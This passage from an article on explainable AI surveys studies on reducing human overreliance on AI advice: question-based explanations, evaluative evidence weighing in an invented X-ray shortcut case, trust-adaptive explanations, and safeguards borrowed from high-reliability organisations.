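Miller also criticises explanations that contrast the AI's answer with an alternative, because they exist to defend the AI's answer. But they can still teach people. In the exercise experiment, Buçinca and colleagues found that people improved their own decision-making more when the explanation compared the AI's choice with the one they would probably have made than when it covered only the AI's choice. The comparison did not reduce their accuracy. So a recommendation can make people better at a task if its explanation addresses the mistake they were about to make.

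### Turning the explanation into a question

In *Don't Just Tell Me, Ask Me*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2023) rephrased AI explanations as questions without changing their content. Their participants judged whether statements about divisive social issues were logically valid. To take an invented example, someone might argue that cycle lanes cause traffic jams because one new lane caused a jam. An AI would ordinarily explain that this argument is invalid because one case doesn't prove a general rule. It could instead ask, "If one cycle lane caused a jam, does it follow that they all do?" The user then has to work out the answer before judging the statement.

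The 204 participants recognised flawed statements more often when the AI asked them questions than when it gave explanations or they had no help. The AI that gave explanations was always right, so participants could have avoided every mistake by following it. The questions therefore helped people who would otherwise have failed to use good advice. The experiment included no bad advice, so it could not show whether questions protect people against it.

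A general increase in doubt could explain part of the gain. The MIT Media Lab project page *AI Systems that Use Questioning to Improve Critical Thinking* reports that questions also made people want more information before making up their minds. Someone who became suspicious of every statement would catch more flawed ones but also reject more sound ones. In signal detection theory, this would be a change in response criterion (c) without a change in sensitivity (d′).

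Questions can also waste time. In the pilot study for *Critical Inker* (2026), a writing tool, four people received questions about the logic of their essays. One complained about a question that the next few sentences of the essay answered, though arguing with the tool still helped to develop the point. Microsoft's *AI-framed questioning* recommends questioning to encourage critical thinking, but warns that measures against overreliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with actual users.

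### One X-ray, three displays

An invented case shows how these designs differ. A breathless patient has heart failure, and the chest X-ray shows an enlarged heart and some haze at the base of the left lung. The X-ray also carries a marker from a ward that treats many people with pneumonia. The model has learned to associate that marker with pneumonia, so it wrongly favours that diagnosis.

With an ordinary heat map, the radiologist sees the word "pneumonia", a bright patch over the haze, and a fainter one over the marker. Haze is a reasonable sign of pneumonia, so the radiologist may agree within seconds, and nothing on the screen draws attention to the heart.

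With evaluative AI, the tool lists pneumonia and heart failure as possibilities, and the radiologist selects pneumonia. Le and colleagues measured the weight of each piece of evidence like this:

weight = log (how often the finding occurs with this diagnosis ÷ how often it occurs with the others)

| Finding | With pneumonia | With other diagnoses | Weight for pneumonia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haze at the base of the lung | 60% | 20% | +1.1 |
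| Enlarged heart | 15% | 45% | −1.1 |
| The ward's marker | 40% | 10% | +1.4 |

If the findings are independent, the weights add up to +1.4, which multiplies the odds of pneumonia by four. But the radiologist knows that a marker is not evidence about the lungs. Le and colleagues suggest discounting irrelevant evidence, just as a skin specialist would disregard dense hair in a photograph of a lesion. Without the marker, the weights add up to zero, and the enlarged heart is a good reason to consider heart failure next.

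This takes longer than glancing at a heat map, and it works only if the software can list the marker as a separate finding. The radiologist would find it much harder to discount a shortcut if the software combined it with a genuine sign of disease in one finding. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a tool that produces similar evidence for skin images from concepts it finds in them.

The tool could instead display a question, such as "Could an enlarged heart explain the haze?" The radiologist can check this in a few seconds. But the software would produce this question only if it rated heart failure as a serious possibility. A model that rated pneumonia as much more likely might instead produce "Is there haze at the base of the left lung?", and the correct answer would make the radiologist more confident in the wrong diagnosis.

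Neither question would help the radiologist understand the model. *Questions* (2025) proposes a way to generate questions about the model's recommendation as well as the decision. A question such as "Should the marker in the corner affect this diagnosis?" could lead the radiologist to discover the shortcut.

### Matching the explanation to the user's trust

In *Adjust for Trust*, Srinivasan and Thomason (2026) kept the AI's recommendation but varied the explanation according to how much the user trusted the AI. They used the online platform Prolific to recruit graduates to answer school science questions and doctors to diagnose patients from written symptoms. Each group had 30 graduates or 20 doctors, and most of the experiments used a simulated AI.

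Participants answered each of 30 problems alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10. In the full version of the design, this rating determined what they saw on the next problem:

| Trust rating | Explanation on the next problem |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | Three or four sentences supporting the AI's answer |
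| 5 to 8 | None |
| 9 or 10 | One or two reasons why the AI's answer might be wrong |

The doctors' trust in the AI strongly affected whether they followed its diagnoses. They accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

The researchers measured total inappropriate reliance by adding the rates of overreliance and underreliance. When trust was low, supporting explanations reduced this total by 9% to 38%, depending on the task and the AI. The 38% in the paper's summary is the best of these low-trust results. When trust was high, counter-explanations, which give reasons to doubt the AI's answer, reduced the total by 19% to 36%. Showing explanations all the time worked less well, and constant supporting explanations made the doctors less accurate.

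The approach also worked with a real language model. Among graduates answering science questions, underreliance at low trust was 44.4% with the changing explanations and 65.1% without them. Overreliance at high trust was 42.4% with them and 56.4% without them.

Some of the benefit may have come from waiting. People who saw a supporting explanation had to wait 15 seconds before answering, and no group with low trust had the same wait without an explanation. In a separate test, a ten-second pause without an explanation after the AI's answer reduced overreliance when trust was high. The comparisons also cover only moments when trust was low or high, and the explanations could have changed who reached those levels.

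Low trust was sometimes justified, since the doctors were right 74% of the time on their own and the simulated AI about 71%. Giving doubtful users only arguments in the tool's favour is a form of persuasion, and Srinivasan and Thomason warn against using the method to manipulate people.

A hospital would also struggle to copy the design. Doctors would have to rate their trust after every case, and they often don't find out soon whether a diagnosis was right. The researchers tried to infer trust from the results of earlier problems instead, but their best estimate correlated only moderately with the ratings (r = 0.51), and none of their methods reliably detected very low or very high trust.

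### Seams, doubt, dissent and monitoring

Kaur and colleagues based their four proposals on organisations that avoid disasters despite doing dangerous work, such as air traffic control centres and nuclear power plants. People in these organisations constantly look for small failures and are reluctant to accept simple explanations for them. The proposals are broad, and the evidence for them comes mostly from experiments on narrower designs.

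Seamful design means showing the gaps and complications that a smooth interface usually hides, for instance by letting users change a model's inputs and see how the output changes. Ehsan and colleagues turned the idea into a design process in *Seamful XAI* (2022) and tried it with 43 AI practitioners and users. The process helped participants foresee harms and trace the causes to particular stages in an AI system's development and use. This is encouraging for people who plan such tools, but it doesn't show that a doctor who sees the gaps will judge a prediction better.

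Inducing skepticism means giving users reasons to question an output. A tool could prompt users to consider whether a feature's score makes sense, or show the least important features instead of the most important ones. A doctor might then notice that a model for pneumonia gave almost no weight to the patient's fever. The experiments with questions and counter-explanations support this proposal. However, both kinds of experiment gave people a specific reason for doubt, and a vaguer prompt may not work as well.

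Adversarial design relies on other people to object. Members of a care team might each review a diagnosis before discussing it, or look at the same output in different contexts. If each of three people independently has a 30% chance of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one notices is about 66% (1 − 0.7³). But if the same convincing heat map misleads all three, the extra reviewers add little. In the hotel-review experiment, people followed fewer wrong predictions when a second model disagreed with the first. This offers some support for the design, though the experiment didn't test disagreement between people. Extra reviewers also take up hospital staff time on every case, including the many that the AI gets right.

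Under the last proposal, continuous monitoring and feedback, staff at every level report failures and the organisation investigates them. This can reveal faults that no explanation of a single case would show, as tests on X-rays from outside sources did for the COVID-19 classifiers.

Kaur and colleagues suggest asking doctors to explain why they disregarded a prediction. These explanations would be useful but would cover only the errors that doctors noticed. If a hospital's doctors did as badly with wrong advice as the physicians in the experiment with boxes and typical examples, most of the model's errors would be missing from its record of rejected predictions. The hospital would also have to compare predictions with later test results, including when the doctor and the model agreed.
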